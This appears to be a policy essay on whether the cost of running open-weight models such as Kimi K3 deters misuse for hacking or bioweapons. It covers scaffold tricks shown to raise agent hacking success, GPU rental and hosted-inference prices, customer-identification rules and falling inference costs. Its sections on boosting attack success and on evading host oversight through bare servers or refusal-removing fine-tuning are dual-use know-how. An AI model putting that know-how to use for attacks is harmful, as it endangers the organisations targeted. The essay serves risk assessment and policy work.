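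To make its latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking, Moonshot removed data about hacking from its training while keeping general programming data. The model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own test, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If these were success rates per attempt, the restrictions would raise the average cost of a success by about 12 per cent, which is too little to deter anyone. The restrictions would matter far more if they eliminated some abilities, but an average score can't show that. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the results, and K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor.

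### What a scaffold does

A Security ran all seven models in the same scaffold, which divides the work among four agents. Most scaffolds are simpler. They give the model a task and a list of tools, carry out each action it requests, return the result, and repeat until the task is finished or the budget runs out. They also control how many rounds the model gets, which parts of a long session stay in its context, and what happens after an error.

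Wei and colleagues measured how much an attacker could improve such a system with a fixed budget of eight hours on an H100 GPU, which cost less than $36 at the cloud price they used. They ran Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in an existing scaffold from New York University, on tasks from a hacking competition for high-school students. With up to 20 rounds per attempt, the model solved 58 per cent of the 36 test tasks on its first try.

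They then tried five changes:

- giving the model more attempts
- allowing more rounds in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its instructions after a failure
- training the model further on its own successful sessions
- having the model redesign the scaffold's sequence of steps

None of these required outside expertise or a stronger model. The best raised the success rate by more than 40 per cent in relative terms, to above 81 per cent.

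Rewriting the instructions worked best, even though it took only one extra request to the model after each failure. More attempts and more rounds also helped a lot, but with diminishing returns, partly because the model often got stuck repeating the same command. Training on just 33 successful sessions improved results on tasks the model hadn't seen. Wei and colleagues also found that longer training made the model's answers less varied, which reduced the benefit of trying again.

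The headline gain is less impressive than it sounds because it compares one attempt with several. If every task had the same 58 per cent chance of success, at least one of two independent attempts would succeed 82 per cent of the time. Retrying helps less than that in practice because real tasks vary in difficulty, and rewriting the instructions did beat plain retries. But the experiment mostly shows how little computing it takes to try again on a target that doesn't change. Against a live network, only improvements made before the attack count, and Wei and colleagues found that these used much more computing. The model was also small and the tasks easy, so the same percentage may not apply to Kimi K3 or to a real company.

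Other tests of scaffolds gave mixed results. A simple reminder about the available tools noticeably improved the quantized Gemma model in Jang and colleagues' tests, while Kimi K3 scored almost the same on a programming test with Moonshot's scaffold as with another. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that a brief trial of scaffolding for hacking was "minimally effective", although OpenAI assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars when it tested gpt-oss. A better scaffold seems to help a lot when a model keeps failing for a reason that software can fix, such as forgetting what it has tried, but may otherwise add almost nothing.

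### Whether scaffolding keeps unskilled people out

Tse and colleagues place the ability to build agents around a model at the level of professional teams. Building a good scaffold takes programming skill and a lot of testing, and using it for hacking also requires knowing what a successful attack looks like. If every attacker had to do this work alone, it would exclude most people who can afford a $46 run.

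But a scaffold is software, so only one person has to write it. Wei and colleagues built on another university's scaffold and published their own code, as researchers normally do. Vendors and hobbyists also share agent software, mostly for legitimate work such as programming and security testing. A user who can't write a scaffold may be able to install one, and can ask a model for help if the installation fails. The Princeton researchers expect their changes to help less sophisticated attackers as well, because the changes relied on the model's own feedback.

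Newer models may also depend less on the scaffold author's knowledge. In the Zero Energy test, the two Astra models received only an objective, and they built or repaired their own tools. AISI still thinks better scaffolding or a person steering the model could have improved the results, according to Help Net Security. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Scaffolding therefore seems to be a real barrier for a short time after a new model or method appears, but a weak one once somebody has published a working version. Downloading that version doesn't give the user the judgement to choose a target, recognise when the model is on the wrong track, or make use of access after gaining it. These skills matter less to a criminal who can try thousands of poorly defended companies than to someone who wants to get into a particular company.

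## Renting hardware and buying hosted inference

Renting a server and buying hosted inference both remove most of the entry cost. Both also involve a provider that may ask who its customers are or notice what they are doing.

### Renting against buying

IntuitionLabs (2026), a consultancy that compiles prices from other guides, put a server with eight H100s at $250,000 to $320,000 in August 2026, and one with eight of the newer H200s at $320,000 to $420,000. Large cloud companies rent out the eight-H100 server on demand, so customers pay only for the hours they use and can stop at any time. *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (Laurent, 2026) lists that server at $55.04 an hour on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and $88.49 on Google Cloud.

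Smaller companies charge much less. In mid-October the median advertised price of a single H100 was $3.53 an hour, and an index of actual transactions at smaller cloud companies was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists $1.49 at Vast.ai, an online marketplace for GPU time. The table multiplies the single-GPU prices by eight.

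| Price for eight H100s | One hour | Weekend (48 hours) | Month (30 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | $88.49 | $4,248 | $63,713 |
| AWS | $55.04 | $2,642 | $39,629 |
| Median advertised price | $28.24 | $1,356 | $20,333 |
| Transaction index | $21.92 | $1,052 | $15,782 |
| Vast.ai's lowest price | $11.92 | $572 | $8,582 |

The last row may understate the cost, because a marketplace's cheapest GPUs may be in separate machines, and a large model needs all eight GPUs to exchange data quickly.

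Renting the server day and night at the transaction price would take almost 16 months to cost more than buying it for $250,000. At AWS's price it would take about six months. The buyer also pays for electricity, cooling and repairs, which the rent includes, but can sell the server afterwards. In China, *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, from the price-reporting service SMM, reports a quote of 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server that rented for at most 85,000 yuan a month, so a buyer would need 40 months to break even. SMM cautions that a single quote doesn't establish the market price.

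Buying makes sense for a business that uses its server constantly. Someone planning a single attack might need one for a few days.

Kimi K3 needs a more expensive machine, with eight B300s. The cloud company Nebius has charged $9.50 an hour for each B300 since 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). Eight of them cost $76 for an hour, $3,648 for a weekend and $54,720 for a month. A later estimate in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) is $10.85 an hour per GPU, or $86.80 for all eight. A machine that probably costs well over $200,000 to buy can therefore be rented for less than $100 an hour.

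A user who rents hardware may pay for several hours before the model generates any tokens. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 TB, so downloading them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about three and a half hours and costs $264 in rent. With a connection ten times as fast, it takes 21 minutes and costs $26. The user then has to get the serving software to work, and every failed attempt adds to the bill. A beginner could easily spend several hundred dollars this way, which is annoying but hardly a barrier to someone who can afford to rent the hardware for a weekend.

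Availability can matter more than price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) compared the search for GPUs early that year to booking seats on the last flight out. Demand has since pushed rents up, and H200s now cost 160 per cent more to rent than in January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. But a shortage probably hurts companies that need thousands of GPUs more than someone who wants eight for a weekend. Patient users can also save money with interruptible rentals, which the provider may take back at short notice. In June 2026 these cost as little as $2.38 an hour for an H200, against $3.44 on demand, according to gpu-cost.pages.dev's *NVIDIA H200 rental price per hour* (2026).

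### Why hosted inference costs even less

Renting a server is poor value for one person with one task. Sixteen GPUs would cost $152 an hour at Nebius's B300 price. At the single-user speeds vLLM's engineers measured on sixteen similar chips, a million tokens would cost about $358, or $114 with the small helper model.

GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46 for a 100-million-token run in AISI's tests. If GLM-5.2 generated a tenth of those tokens, Kimi K3 would need 7.5 to 23.5 hours to generate the same 10 million on the sixteen rented GPUs, which would cost $1,100 to $3,600. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but most of the gap comes from batching, which means reading the weights once for many customers' conversations.

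Suppose a server costs *h* dollars per second, takes *w* seconds to read the weights, and needs another *u* seconds of work for each conversation. With *N* conversations in the batch, each token costs

*c*(*N*) = *h* × (*w*/*N* + *u*).

A hypothetical server rents for $72 an hour, or two cents a second. At each step, it takes 20 milliseconds to read the weights and another 0.2 milliseconds for each conversation. A single user gets a token every 20.2 milliseconds and pays $404 per million tokens. With 64 users, each step takes 32.8 milliseconds but produces 64 tokens, so a million tokens cost $10.25, about a fortieth as much. Each user gets about 30 tokens per second instead of 50, a difference many wouldn't notice.

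Each increase in batch size saves less than the one before. In this example the cost can never fall below $4 per million tokens, because each conversation still needs 0.2 milliseconds of server time per token. The minimum is higher for long sessions, in which the server must also read a large key-value cache for each user. These caches also limit how many conversations fit in memory. A host must also pay for its machines when few customers are using them, such as at night. If an average of 16 customers share the server, a million tokens cost $29.

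Mixture-of-experts models complicate the picture, because the tokens in a batch need different experts. If Kimi K3 chose its 16 experts out of 896 at random, a batch of *N* tokens would need a share of

1 − (1 − 16/896)*ᴺ*

of the experts. The table applies this to the model's published size at 4.25 bits per parameter.

| Conversations in the batch | Share of experts needed | Data read per step | Data read per token |
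|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 55 GB | 55 GB |
| 64 | 68% | 1,030 GB | 16 GB |
| 256 | 99% | 1,470 GB | 5.8 GB |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,490 GB | 1.5 GB |

When a server runs a model like Kimi K3 for 64 simultaneous users, it reads about 3.4 times less data per token than it would for one user, compared with 64 times less for a conventional model. Time per token probably falls by more than a factor of 3.4, because reading isn't the main delay on a big server and a batch also shares some of the other delays. Still, a host with hundreds of simultaneous customers benefits much more from batching than a small research group that shares a server.

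One person can fill a whole batch. An attacker who needs 29 runs to be fairly sure of one success can start them all at once on a rented server, and in the simple example above a million tokens would then cost about $18 instead of $404. Renting a private machine is therefore expensive per token for a person with one question and fairly cheap for a criminal who attacks many targets in parallel. The higher price may not matter to the person with one question, since a 50,000-token answer would still cost only about $20, plus the cost of setting up the machine.

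### Whether large models need the cloud

Amodei's remark that somebody has to host a big model in the cloud is true for individuals who want fast service, but not in general. Patient users can run even Kimi K3 slowly on much cheaper hardware, and a criminal group or a government can buy the server.

For everyone else, the level of protection the cloud offers depends on what they buy. With hosted inference, every prompt and answer passes through the host's software, so the host can filter requests, keep records linked to the paying customer, and close the account. It could also notice if the same customer tried the same attack 29 times.

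A company that rents out a bare server gives control of the machine to the customer, who installs the model and the serving software. The company can see the payment details, the hours of use, the amount of data going in and out, and how hard the GPUs are working. It normally can't see the conversation, so it is hard for the company to tell whether a model is writing malicious code or ordinary code.

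People who rent bare servers leave account and billing records, unlike the home users Zhang and colleagues describe, but there is usually no record of what they asked the model. An investigator could learn that someone rented eight GPUs on the weekend of an attack. That might help confirm an existing suspicion, but it would rarely be enough to make someone a suspect.

A host's refusal to serve a customer is also less effective with open weights. When OpenAI restricts a version of GPT-6 Sol to approved customers, nobody else can offer that model. But if one host of Kimi K3 bans a customer, another can sell that person access, so a careless host undermines the careful ones. Moonshot has some influence over hosts because companies above its revenue threshold need its agreement to sell access, and it could make customer checks a condition. Smaller hosts don't need an agreement, though, and the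 condition wouldn't affect people who rent a server and run the model privately.

### Checks in practice

Cloud companies normally ask for contact details and a payment method so that they can bill customers. If genuine, these details identify who is paying, but not what they plan to do with the service. The hosting companies that AISI used evidently didn't stop its long simulated attacks. This is weak evidence about how they would treat a criminal, because AISI is a government body and may have told them what it was doing, and the targets were not real.

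The strictest known checks concern large customers and China. Nvidia now requires smaller cloud companies to list their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates GPUs to them. Faisal (2026) reports this in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, citing The Information, a technology news site, and adds that Nvidia declined to comment. Nvidia has also said that it will stop selling AI chips to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Such a customer list may help Nvidia find a Chinese developer that rents thousands of GPUs, but it is unlikely to reveal what someone did with eight GPUs over a weekend.

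### The law on identifying cloud customers

The US has considered a general customer identification rule for years. A January 2021 executive order required the Commerce Department to propose "know your customer" rules to counter hackers who use rented infrastructure, according to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The term comes from banking, where banks must establish who their customers are.

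On 29 January 2024, the US Department of Commerce published a proposal to require US companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, to verify the identity of foreign customers and report large AI training runs, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The proposal would also let the Secretary of Commerce grant exemptions or restrict customers from particular countries. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws that is based on a March 2025 copy of the document, lists the proposal as not enacted.

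Even if it became law, the proposal would leave large gaps for open-weight models. American customers wouldn't have to identify themselves. The reporting duty covers training, but an attacker who has downloaded Kimi K3 only needs inference, perhaps with a little fine-tuning to remove refusals. A foreign attacker who rented a US server would at least have to give a name and some evidence for it.

The Remote Access Security Act would restrict Chinese companies' use of controlled American chips in data centres abroad. US law already limits which chips these companies can buy, but they could get round these limits by renting chips in a third country. NDTV Profit reports that the US government has accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres. By 17 November 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the bill but the Senate had not.

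BIS then issued a rule without waiting for the Senate. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside export rules because the seller ships nothing to the user. The law firm adds that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. A court might therefore ask whether BIS had the authority to issue the rule.

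The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. These are companies headquartered, or with a parent company headquartered, in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargoes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among the group's 22 members. Data centres that already serve such companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

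Under the rule, BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier has to resolve the matter before going ahead. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data centres may also have to find out about their customers' customers, because the rule covers computing sold through intermediaries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also applies when someone uses remote computing to train models for the restricted companies.

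The rule's threshold is so high that it is nearly irrelevant to a lone attacker. Twelve million units correspond to about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited by The Vanguard USA, and a server with eight of them has about 1 per cent of that computing power. The rule also depends on where a company is based and who owns it, which has no bearing on whether an individual in London or Texas plans to attack a hospital. Its main benefit for preventing misuse may be indirect, since data centres that build a system for checking customers could later extend it to smaller customers.

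Two other measures would give governments more information. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister said in November that the country's data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Neither measure would require a company to identify a customer who rents a single server.

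### Objections to customer checks

*A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that identification rules for AI would endanger privacy and free speech and slow innovation. In its hypothetical example, a developer has to ask a business customer how many accounts it wants, what share will do security work, and what that work involves. Companies might avoid security research to escape such questions, which would leave everyone less well defended.

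This objection is strongest against rules that make hosts read or classify what people ask. A rule for bare servers could require hosts to verify customers' identities without access to their conversations. But a list of names can still leak, and a dissident or journalist may have good reasons not to be on it.

Legislators could exempt small customers to protect most people's privacy, just as American banks report only cash transactions above $10,000. But dangerous uses of AI can also be small. For less than $10,000, an attacker could pay for more than 200 runs of GLM-5.2 or rent eight B300s for a weekend. A limit low enough to cover these purchases would also cover many students and start-ups.

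Small jobs also look ordinary. Cato doubts that companies or regulators could separate risky security work from the routine kind, and expects that governments would probably cover too much. Hosts of open models have the same difficulty, because a prompt that asks for flaws in a program could come from its owner or from a thief. A host that sees the whole session has more evidence, for example whether the model is working on a file or attacking somebody's live network. The owner of a bare server can't easily tell the difference. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), an industry group's response to the January 2024 proposal, argued that providers should be able to rely on customers' own statements about their AI models. An attacker would lie in such a statement, though the lie might later help a prosecutor.

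Cato would prefer governments to try higher penalties, more enforcement and better security first. Better security helps no matter who the attacker is. Higher penalties work only on people who expect to be caught and mind the punishment, and identification makes it more likely that police will catch them. The two approaches therefore depend on each other more than Cato acknowledges.

Foreign providers are harder to regulate. If American companies demand identification, a customer can go to a provider in a country that doesn't require it. SMM's price lists show that China has an active rental market that includes H100s. Supporters of controls can reply that the November rule reaches data centres abroad through their supply of American chips, and that BIS could lower the threshold. But enforcing a rule on every rented server worldwide would take far more work than watching a few hundred large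 data centres, and BIS would need help from governments that may not want to cooperate.

Some criminals use stolen computing power or accounts, so list prices overstate what they pay. An identity check may also lead only to the victim.

Customer checks would probably work best against crimes that people repeat. A fraudster who needs a new identity for every account faces a small extra burden each time, and one mistake may expose the earlier crimes. Someone in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves, needs to pass the check only once and may not care about being identified afterwards. A check helps against such a person only if the company refuses the sale or someone acts on a warning before the attack.

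## How fast running costs fall

The prices in the previous sections are all from 2026. If they fall quickly, a cost that excludes most people this year may exclude almost nobody in three years. The price of a given level of ability, such as a certain score on a science exam, falls sharply every year, while the price of the most capable models on the market tends to rise. GPUs provide more computing for the money over the long run, but they became more expensive to rent in 2026.

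### The price of a fixed level of ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports that the price of a token at a constant level of performance fell by more than a factor of ten between April 2023 and March 2025. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the rate of decline ranged from a factor of 9 to a factor of 900 a year, depending on the score chosen.

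Falling token prices can overstate the drop in running costs, because newer models often use many more tokens per answer. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens and answers a question in 2,000 tokens, while a newer one costs $1 per million but uses 10,000 tokens to reason and answer. The price per token has fallen by 90%, but the price of the answer has only halved, from 2 cents to 1.

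Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore priced whole tests. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted the equation

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × *t*,

where *t* is the time in years and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which allows for the fact that a gain from 98 to 99 per cent is harder than one from 50 to 51. For an unchanged score, the price falls by a factor of *e*^(−β₂) a year.

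Among the models that offered the best value when they were released, running costs fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The yearly factor was 11.7 on competition mathematics and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes faults in real software. Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as five to ten times cheaper a year.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, finds a faster rate. The report tracks the lowest cost of reaching each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that this is four times faster than the fall in the price of DNA sequencing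 and six times faster than that of computing. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* cautions that the comparison uses scores of at least 81.25 per cent on a single benchmark, GPQA Diamond, and that the AI figures before 2023 are extrapolations.

Single examples can show much faster falls than the average. The economist Alex Tabarrok cites one from the same report in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026). In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond at about $0.30 a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question. That is a 725-fold fall in under 18 months, or roughly 80-fold a year, six times the report's average.

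Costs on the five benchmarks fell by 66 per cent a quarter at first and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later, according to DonanımHaber's article on the Epoch report, *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*. Those rates would cut costs by factors of about 75 and 4.7 over a year. On some tests the cost fell steadily, while on others it stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

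### Why the estimates disagree

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, finds a far slower fall. He used 21,024 list prices, and capability scores he estimated from many benchmarks, to calculate how the price of a token changed for models of equal capability. It fell by about 40 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, or by a factor of 1.67 a year. Other ways of handling errors in the capability scores gave factors from 1.4 to 2.4. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered his data. The price did not fall from January to July 2026.

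An earlier version of the paper also reported a fall in the price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew that result in November 2026. He had measured how many tokens each model uses per task only once, in the summer of 2026, and had applied that measurement to all the earlier months, so he can't tell whether the price rose or fell. He also can't test Roodman's result, because his figures cover only 14 of the 87 models that were at some point the cheapest way to reach a given score.

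| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A token, at a fixed score | 2023 to 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| Roodman | The cheapest way to a fixed score | Since 2023 | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all models | A whole test, at a fixed score | 2024 to 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, open models only | A whole test, at a fixed score | 2024 to 2025 | About 4.6 |
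| Zhu | A token, averaged over models of equal capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.67 |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods, and prices probably fell unusually fast in the technology's early years. They also depend on the score chosen. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of reaching the highest band of science scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest band.

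The estimates also differ because Zhu's main figure covers the whole market, including poor-value models, while Roodman, like Gundlach and colleagues, follows a buyer who always switches to the best deal. An attacker resembles that buyer, because any model that can do the job is good enough. But the difference in buyers doesn't explain the whole gap, since Zhu also followed only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, and its price per token still fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3 a year. His token prices leave out any saving from models that need fewer tokens, which Roodman's cost per question includes.

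The figure of 4.6 is the most relevant to open-weight models. Both models in Tabarrok's example are closed, as are many of the models behind the faster rates. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the prices of open models reflect technical progress more clearly, because any company can host these models and competition keeps their prices near the cost of the GPUs. Closed models became cheaper partly because their developers had to cut profit margins.

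### The price of the best ability

The cost of setting a new record rose even as the cost of reaching a given score fell. Gundlach and colleagues found that, on the same three tests, the cost of running the best model available grew by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, though each trend is based on only five to seven record-setting models. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when its o3 model set a record on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

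The cost of achieving a given result can fall while the cost of setting a new record rises. If a given result becomes ten times cheaper to compute, but a slightly better one takes 100 times as much computing, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the apparent progress disappears when Gundlach and colleagues hold the cost of the test constant.

For agents, much of the increase comes from attempting longer jobs. A reply to Ord published by Epoch AI points out that harder tasks often need more steps whatever the model. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, compares the cost with human wages. On the longest tasks that frontier models complete half the time, the models cost about 3 per cent as much as a person. That share hasn't risen as the tasks got longer, so an hour's worth of work has not become more expensive. If an expert charges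 $100 an hour, AISI's 20-hour network attack would cost $2,000 in human work, and 3 per cent of that is $60, in line with AISI's estimates for every model except DeepSeek's.

The largest open models have grown too. Kimi K3 has seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, a leading open model of early 2025, but its 4-bit weights take less than twice as much memory as Llama's 16-bit ones. A fast machine for either model costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the cost of hardware has changed much less than the models' size. This fits Amodei's prediction that the price of the best models would stay about the same.

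Developers can't easily repeat that saving by going far below 4 bits, and another sevenfold increase in parameters would bring a 4-bit model to about 11 TB. But the largest open models don't grow with every release, as Kimi K3.1 Pro showed.

### The price of hardware

The cost of reaching a given score falls much faster than hardware improves. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of computing drops by 30 per cent a year, or a factor of 1.4. Dividing the yearly 4.6-fold fall in cost for open models by 1.4 leaves a factor of about 3.2 for better algorithms, including better training data and mixture-of-experts designs. In earlier estimates collected by Epoch AI, computing per dollar doubles every 2.3 to 4.4 years.

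In 2026, however, GPU rents rose. The rent for an H200 has gone up 160 per cent since January. If computing per dollar normally improves by 30 per cent a year, that increase cancels more than three and a half years of progress for anyone renting one. The AI chips overview in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, updated in November, describes demand as still exceeding supply.

Higher GPU rents probably raise prices for users of open models sooner than for users of closed ones. The companies that host Kimi K3 compete with each other, so they have little profit to give up and must pass on the cost of their GPUs. This may be part of why Zhu's index stopped falling in early 2026, though he doesn't test that explanation.

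The entry cost depends mainly on memory, so a shortage of memory chips, like the one in 2026, can keep the largest models unaffordable even while processors get faster. Such a shortage has less effect on people who use hosted inference.

Newer chips seem to suit agents particularly well. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Its index for comparing chips accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. These figures don't measure cost, and companies' demand for agents has also grown.

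### What fits on a gaming card

If small models catch up, people can run capable models without waiting for big machines to become cheap. Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on one high-end gaming GPU, an Nvidia RTX 5090 that it prices at under $2,500, match the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. Its older estimate of the lag for open models of any size was 5 to 22 months, and AISI's more recent estimate for cyber skills is 4 to 7 months.

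EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG, scored 74 per cent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 per cent seven months earlier. In LMArena's ranking, which is based on which answers people prefer, one of Alibaba's small Qwen3 models reached a level in July 2025 that the best models had passed between October and December 2024.

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. The comparison also stops in August 2025 and doesn't include long agentic tasks. A 32-billion-parameter model that matches o1's scientific knowledge may still fail a few steps into a network attack. For someone who wants answers to hard questions, though, the finding seriously weakens the view that entry costs offer protection, because it suggests that an ability which needs a $200,000 server when it first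 appears in an open model may run on a home computer about a year later.

### How long a cost barrier lasts

Suppose a success costs *C* today, a person can spend *B*, and the price falls by a factor of *f* each year. After *t* years the cost is *C*/*f ᵗ*. Setting this equal to *B* gives the delay in years:

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln *f*.

If a success costs $10,000 and a person has $100, they will be able to afford it in 2.9 years if costs fall fivefold each year, 2.0 years if they fall tenfold and 1.2 years if they fall fiftyfold. The table adds some of the measured rates.

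| Yearly price fall | From $10,000 to $1,000 | From $10,000 to $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.67 times (Zhu) | 4.5 years | 9.0 years |
| 4.6 times (open models) | 1.5 years | 3.0 years |
| 5 times | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| 13 times (Roodman) | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 50 times | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |

The delay grows only with the logarithm of the cost. If costs fall tenfold each year, making an attack ten times more expensive delays it by one more year, whether it originally cost $1,000 or $100,000. Uncertainty about how fast costs fall matters more. A person with $100 waits three times as long at Zhu's rate as at the rate for open models.

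If the slowdown in the Epoch data begins when a model first reaches a given score, the formula's constant rate is also too simple. If the quarterly fall slowed evenly from 66 to 32 per cent over two years, a new ability would become 100 times cheaper in about 1.4 years, while one that was already two years old would take another three years. New dangerous abilities would therefore become affordable faster than the average rate implies.

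Prices also fall in jumps. The price of using an ability may stay at $10,000 for a year and then drop to $500 on the day somebody publishes a more efficient model, so a government that watches the price may get no warning.

The delays are much longer if only hardware improves. At an improvement of 30 per cent a year, a $250,000 server would take about 12 years to fall to $10,000. This figure applies to someone who wants to run one particular large model privately and fast. Someone who only needs the model's capabilities will probably find a smaller model that has them long before then.

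### The rate for long agentic runs

None of these studies measures the price of anything like a 100-million-token attack on a network. The closest test is SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to read a body of code, change it and get the result to work. Gundlach and colleagues had only 13 data points for this test. They estimate that the price falls 4.7-fold each year, with a 90 per cent interval of 0.68 to 32. A factor of 0.68 would mean that the price rises by almost half every year. The fall from $10,000 to $100 could therefore take as little as 1.3 years, or it could never happen.

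At AISI's prices, GLM-5.2 got about as far in the network attack as Claude Opus 4.5, for $46 a run instead of about $85. If GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, the cost fell roughly three to six times a year. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 on short tasks that both models always solved, but it fell well short on the longer network attack. The cheapest models seem to become good enough for short tasks before long ones, so the cost of long attacks probably falls more slowly than rates measured on exam questions suggest.

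A roughly fivefold fall in running costs each year seems a reasonable guess for long tasks with open models, and at that rate costs would fall a hundredfold in about three years. This is only a guess, because the AISI check compares two models and the software data are consistent with almost any rate. Rising compute rents could slow the fall for a year or two, while one very efficient open model could bring about most of the hundredfold fall at once.

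The cost of doing a task with an open model also starts to fall only once an open model can do it. If a closed model can first carry out an attack today, people who depend on open weights have to wait for an open model to catch up, and then for the price to fall.

### Whether a rising frontier keeps people out

Attack and defence are not purely a contest between models, which weakens the argument that running costs offer protection by keeping attackers with little money behind. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes how reasoning models do better the more one spends on running them, while any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper. On this argument, each new ability is at first so expensive that only rich users have it. By the time others can afford it, companies and governments have better models of their own and have had a year or more to prepare.

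But some dangers don't depend on having the best model. If a model is capable enough to guide a beginner through making a pathogen, it remains just as useful for that purpose when a better and more expensive model appears, and its price keeps falling. The 3-to-18-fold yearly rise in the cost of setting records is irrelevant to an attacker who doesn't need a record-setting model.

How well this holds depends on whether the required level of ability really stays put. In hacking it tends to rise, since companies repair flaws and install better defences, partly with the help of the same models. If better defences raise the cost of a successful attack by a factor of *g* each year, the delay becomes

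*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*f*/*g*).

With *f* at 5 and *g* at 2, the cost takes five years to fall from $10,000 to $100, instead of 2.9. If *g* is as large as *f*, the attack never gets cheaper. Well-run companies might keep *g* that high. A small hospital that doesn't update its software has a *g* close to 1, so attacks on it get cheaper at almost the full rate.

Biology gives defenders less help of this kind, because immune systems can't be updated every month. Amodei expects a defence against an engineered virus to take years to organise. The ability needed to make such a virus may therefore stay nearly constant while the price of running a model with that ability falls. Checks on orders of DNA or laboratory equipment could still make an attack more expensive, and that added cost doesn't fall when inference gets cheaper. A delay of two or three years is valuable only if governments use it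 to introduce such checks or build up vaccine production.

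## What a cost threshold does to the number of people able to cause harm

A high price makes a dangerous model safer only if it excludes people who would otherwise do harm with it. The argument from cost to safety has four premises:

1. Using the dangerous ability takes a substantial amount of computing.
2. Only a small share of people can pay for it.
3. People who are willing and skilled enough to cause the harm are no more likely than anyone else to have the money.
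4. Expected harm falls in proportion to the number of people who could cause it.

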